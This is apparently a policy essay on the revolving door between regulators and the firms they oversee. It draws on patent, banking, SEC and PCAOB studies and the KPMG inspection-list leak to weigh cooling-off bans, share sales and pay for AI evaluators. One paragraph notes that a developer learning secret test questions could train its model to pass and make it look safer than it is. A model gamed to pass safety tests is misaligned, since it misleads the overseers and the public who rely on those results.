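The best evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US patent office, where many examiners leave for law firms that handle inventors' applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann report that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally grant about 67 of every 100 applications would therefore grant roughly 76 to 79 of every 100 from a future employer.

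The patent office assigns applications almost at random, so a gap like this is unlikely to arise because examiners chose the best applications from firms they knew. An examiner should receive applications of about the same quality from a given firm as her colleagues do. Tabakovic and Wollmann could therefore compare her decisions on that firm's applications with her colleagues' decisions on applications from the same firm, and with her own decisions on other firms' applications. If she grants 80% of the firm's applications and her colleagues grant 70%, although she is no more generous than they are to other firms, the quality of the applications can't easily explain the difference.

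Random assignment doesn't establish the examiner's motive, because her later job wasn't random. The firm may have hired her because it noticed her generosity, or she may always have liked its work. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at other firms near the one that hired her. An examiner who wants to move to a particular city can't know which firm there will have a vacancy, so she has a reason to please them all. Examiners extended much of their leniency to these neighbouring firms, which never hired them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

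The favours seem to have lowered standards. Patents that examiners granted to their later employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a common measure of patent quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann think the problem may be worse at other agencies, because many other regulators gain more pay by leaving than patent examiners do. They still warn against rushing to impose a cooling-off period, since it could keep talented people from becoming examiners.

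### Bank regulators and securities lawyers

Careers in bank regulation follow a different pattern. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them moved to the private sector when and where their agencies were imposing severe penalties, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators won jobs by being lenient. More people also joined the regulators then, as they would if experience with demanding rules were valuable to banks.

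Lucca and colleagues call this test "admittedly naïve" because it compares whole agencies and states. A few examiners who did favours for particular banks would hardly affect the totals. A bank in trouble may also hire a former regulator for his contacts, so the pattern doesn't prove that banks were paying for expertise.

deHaan and colleagues studied individual decisions. They followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms, some of which defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined firms that specialised in such cases had been tougher than their colleagues while in government. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile for specialisation instead of the median, damages were 28% higher. Criminal proceedings were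 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

deHaan and colleagues had data only on cases that the SEC had decided to bring, not on investigations that ended without a suit. A lawyer could do a future employer's client a bigger favour by persuading the agency not to sue. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. Contacts may matter more than legal skill in both situations.

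The results for patents and securities may both be right. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes a study of 245 analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts than lenient ones, but an analyst who was lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. An AI evaluator could build a reputation for finding faults while going easy on the one developer she wanted to join. Her average strictness would not reveal this, and there are too few developers for her managers to reliably compare her results at each one with a colleague's.

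### How KPMG got the inspection list

Companies can also gain from the secrets a former overseer knows. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed American companies, and it keeps secret which audits it will inspect until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined.

In 2015, KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, where he had worked on the team that inspected KPMG's audits. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021), Sweet copied confidential files before he left, including the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. His new colleagues asked about the inspections over lunch on his first day. Sweet later testified that a senior partner told him to "remember where [your] paycheck came from".

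Another inspector, Cynthia Holder, passed Sweet confidential material while she still worked for the board, then joined KPMG herself. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the board, phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients that the board planned to inspect. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleges that Wada was looking for a job at KPMG at the time.

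KPMG had already issued its reports on these clients, but it could still edit the supporting papers. Its staff reviewed the papers for seven banks and suggested changes, and the firm's inspection results improved substantially. Other KPMG employees discovered the scheme in 2017 after a second leak, and the firm reported it. The board then inspected ten other bank audits and found deficiencies in how six of them had dealt with possible loan losses.

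KPMG admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $50 million, according to ThinkAdvisor's *KPMG to Pay $50 Million to SEC for Using Stolen Watchdog Data* (2019). Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that an appeals court decided in another case that confidential regulatory information isn't "property" under the federal wire fraud law. The trial court therefore threw out the criminal convictions of Holder and three others who had pleaded guilty, and the government dropped its charges against Wada and the remaining defendant.

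An AI testing body could lose even more from such a leak. A developer that learned the questions in a secret test could train its model to pass, and outsiders might mistake the result for a real improvement in safety. Congress could close the legal gap by making it a crime to disclose confidential AI test plans, whether or not they count as property. The body should also replace its secret tests whenever somebody who knows them joins a developer.

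### What a cooling-off period does

A cooling-off period forbids certain jobs or contacts for a time after someone leaves office. For one year after leaving, senior American federal employees may not contact their former agency on someone else's behalf about any matter on which they want it to act, nor may they represent or advise foreign entities. But they can join a company that the agency oversees and advise it behind the scenes. A senior tester who left the US AI testing centre for OpenAI could, on her first day, help write the company's answers to the centre, as long as someone else sent them.

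These restrictions apply only above a base salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used this threshold to find out how much federal employees value a later job in the private sector. They analysed nearly 22 million payroll records from 2004 to 2021 and estimated how many people would have earned each salary if the threshold had no effect. Their estimate allowed for the usual clusters of people at the top of each pay grade.

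In 33 agencies, significantly more people than expected earned just below the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of staff in these agencies were responding to the restrictions and would accept about $6,400 less a year to avoid them. Consistent with this, SEC staff were exempt until 2013, and their salaries began to bunch below the threshold only from 2014.

The people who stayed below the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues until they came close to it, and then their progress slowed. They were also more likely to leave the government and, if they left, to go into lobbying. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found similar bunching among congressional staff, who face a one-year ban on lobbying their former employers if they earn at least 75% of a member's salary.

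Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used the 2014 change to test whether restrictions make regulators stricter. They compared SEC enforcement lawyers who earned up to $5,000 above the threshold with those up to $5,000 below it. Once the restrictions applied, the lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions relative to those below it, and more of their cases involved fraud or went to a contested lawsuit. This supports the theory that the hope of a private job had made them lenient.

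But the share of lawyers in this narrow band who earned less than the threshold also rose, from 64% before 2014 to 94% afterwards. The few who let their pay rise above it may have been those who never wanted to leave, and they may have been stricter all along.

### What longer or shorter restrictions might achieve

Kalmenovitz and colleagues put their results into a mathematical model to estimate the effects of other rules. In the model, a lenient regulator can expect higher pay in the private sector but risks having the leniency discovered.

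| Change to the current rules | Leniency | Supply of people to government jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions last two years instead of one | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No restrictions | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Leniency costs the regulator twice as much | −50.2% | −4.1% |

Longer restrictions have little effect partly because people can avoid them by keeping their pay down. They would give up almost twice as much pay to avoid a two-year restriction as to avoid a one-year restriction. A year is also a small part of a career. The model measures the burden of a one-year restriction as one year divided by the years left until retirement at 65, which is about 3% for someone who leaves the government at 35.

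An AI evaluator might lose much more from a real ban on working in the industry than the model suggests. If she expects exceptional pay at frontier companies to last only five years, a one-year ban would cost her a fifth of it. The ban should therefore deter favours more than in the model, but also deter more applicants.

The 50% reduction in the last row comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the cost of leniency. In simplified form, a regulator who chooses leniency *l* gains *b* × *l* in expected pay and bears a cost of ½ × *γ* × *l*², where *γ* measures how costly leniency is. The best choice is *l* = *b* ÷ *γ*, so doubling *γ* halves leniency. This doesn't show that an agency could achieve the same reduction by hiring more inspectors. The general point is still convincing, because staff can keep their salaries below a threshold more easily than they can avoid a colleague who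 rechecks their work.

The study's estimates changed between versions. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), an April 2023 version predicted that doubling the restrictions would reduce leniency by 2%, four times the October estimate. A July draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues put the share of staff who responded to the threshold at 31%, not 49%. All the versions predict that changing the length of the restrictions would have only a small effect, and this finding is more reliable than the exact percentages.

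Studies of actual bans give mixed results. Emery and Faccio cite research on American insurance commissioners, 38% of whom moved to the industry after their terms. Those who moved were lenient beforehand, and state laws restricting such moves led to stricter oversight. But Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite a study of public utility commissioners in which restrictions shortened their time in office and made it harder for them to find private work. This suggests that states were getting less able commissioners.

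*Revolving door laws and political selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) found that revolving door laws for state politicians reduced the number of new candidates, especially moderates and independents, and made incumbents less likely to leave. Evaluators are appointed, not elected, but they too might refuse a job that limits what they can do next. A supply model that counts people without measuring their ability would leave out much of that loss.

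### People moving between governments and AI companies

The American and British AI institutes have both recruited from frontier companies, though Collin Burns's removal shows that having worked at one can also end an appointment. American officials are also leaving to join these companies. According to Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump administration officials this year, and OpenAI hired at least three. In September Sihao Huang, former head of the AI team at the White House science and technology office, became Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy. Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy for the national cyber director, joined OpenAI's national security policy team.

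Huang and Lind came from the two White House offices whose leaders the commerce secretary had reportedly invited to co-manage the AI testing centre. No public evidence suggests that either official favoured his later employer. But a restriction that covered only the centre's staff would miss officials like these, who may have more influence than the tester over what happens to a test result.

Eastmoney quoted Michelle Nie Duncan, a policy researcher at the Center for a New American Security, as saying that frontier companies know the administration can affect their business in many ways, including through contracts and export controls. This suggests that the companies want political access as well as expertise. She also thought that officials who want to shape how society governs AI often have more influence inside an AI lab than in government. A higher government salary wouldn't keep those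 officials.

Officials from both parties have made such moves. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), written for the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, argues that AI companies use these hires to get weak regulation and lucrative contracts. The hires alone can't establish this. Investors do value former regulators in finance, where *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that a firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced hiring one. But according to Emery and Faccio, the same study found that firms took fewer risks after these hires, so at least some of the recruits seem to have improved how their employers worked.

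The evidence on contracts is more worrying. Emery and Faccio examined the careers of about 420,000 people in top corporate jobs. When a company hired someone who had left a federal agency less than two years earlier, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in the years after the hire was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. Companies may have hired these people because they already expected more government business. But the companies also became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the price increases were 24% larger. Emery and Faccio found no rise in contracts when the person had left the agency more than two years before the hire, which suggests that inside knowledge and contacts lose their value fairly quickly.

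### Pay, shares and outlook

ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each tester cost $250,000 a year, including office space and benefits, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. Even with twice the budget, the centre could match the companies' pay for only a few testers.

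If an evaluator earns $170,000 and still owns $2 million in shares of her former company, a 10% change in the share price is worth more to her than a year's pay. American criminal law forbids federal employees to work on matters that affect their own financial interests, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. Without one, an evaluator who kept her shares could not work on matters affecting the company she knew best.

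A past job can influence people even after they sell their shares, though the evidence for this is weak. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers. Emery and Faccio describe two older studies of the American communications regulator with conflicting findings on whether members with a background in broadcasting favoured the industry.

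The bigger problem may be that an oversight body's staff all come from the same side. A study of SEC careers published in ProMarket found that none of the senior or middle managers in the agency's enforcement division in January 2020 had worked for law firms that sue companies for shareholders. An AI institute that hired only from frontier laboratories could have the same gap, even if every recruit was honest. Some of its evaluators should come from universities, computer security or groups that have criticised the companies.

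### What each remedy costs in competence

A longer ban on industry jobs reduces a body's competence the most, because it discourages the people companies most want to hire. Frequent turnover makes this worse. If a body has 60 evaluators who stay ten years on average, six leave each year and look for work. If they stay two years, 30 leave each year, and a two-year ban would keep 60 former evaluators out of the industry at any time, as many as the body employs. Rotating evaluators between developers avoids this turnover, because the evaluators stay at the body.

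A narrower ban would deter fewer candidates. If it covered only the developers that an evaluator had examined in the past two years, someone who had examined two out of five could still work for the other three. She might still be harsh in the hope that a rival would reward her, so the body would need to check her work for unfair harshness as well as leniency. The ban should cover working for those developers, not only contacting former colleagues, because a company can benefit from her knowledge without such contact.

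The government could also pay people during the ban. If ten testers left the American centre each year and each received $200,000 to stay out of the industry for a year, the cost would be $2 million, a fifth of the centre's current budget. That is a lot for such a small body, but little compared with the damage a lenient verdict on a dangerous model could cause. Payment would make the ban fairer to younger recruits, who may have few savings.

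An oversight body loses less competence by making recruits sell their shares than by banning later jobs, because recruits keep their knowledge and can return to the industry. It mainly loses people who refuse to sell. There could be many of them now, because OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares and an employee who sells beforehand might miss a large gain. Unlisted shares can also be hard to sell. After a listing, the body could require a sale within a few months. American law lets federal employees postpone the capital gains tax when an ethics rule forces them to sell. But members who have sold their shares could still expect to receive new ones in a later job.

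Higher pay increases competence, but it uses money that a body could spend on computing power. Paying 40 testers $100,000 more each would cost $4 million a year. The raise might still be worthwhile if it kept people longer, because retention is a problem even in established fields. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with only 64% of those who started two decades later, and that the more educated left soonest.

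Performance-related pay and higher base salaries could each cause problems. According to ProMarket's *Joseph Kalmenovitz*, research by Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz found that performance-related pay made regulators work harder but also led the most productive ones to quit for the private sector. A higher base salary could put testers above the pay threshold for post-employment restrictions, and some might turn it down to avoid them. Congress could prevent this by applying the restrictions to everyone who evaluates frontier models, whatever they earn.

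Late-career recruits who plan to retire from an oversight body have less reason to please companies that might otherwise employ them later. But few people have spent a long career on large language models, and those who left a laboratory five years ago may know little about how today's models work. Older recruits would be more useful on a licensing board than in a team that writes tests, because experience of judging evidence and resisting pressure matters more on a board. Even for board members, the rules on later employment should cover consulting and paid directorships, which can be as attractive to a retired person as a full-time job.

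Oversight bodies would lose less expertise if AI evaluation became a lasting profession than under any of the bans. Evaluators could move from a national institute to a university, a foreign institute or an independent auditor, and a reputation for finding faults would help them at each step. Governments could encourage this by recognising one another's training and by paying for senior technical posts, so that good evaluators don't have to become managers or leave. The profession would take years to build, and until then most of the best-paid jobs will be at the developers.

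The profession would also need enough employers that developers neither own nor choose. The PCAOB's inspectors belonged to an old, well-organised profession, but many of its best jobs were at the firms they inspected. Assigning auditors to developers at random would therefore improve government evaluators' incentives too, because the auditing companies that might later hire them would no longer depend on developers' goodwill.
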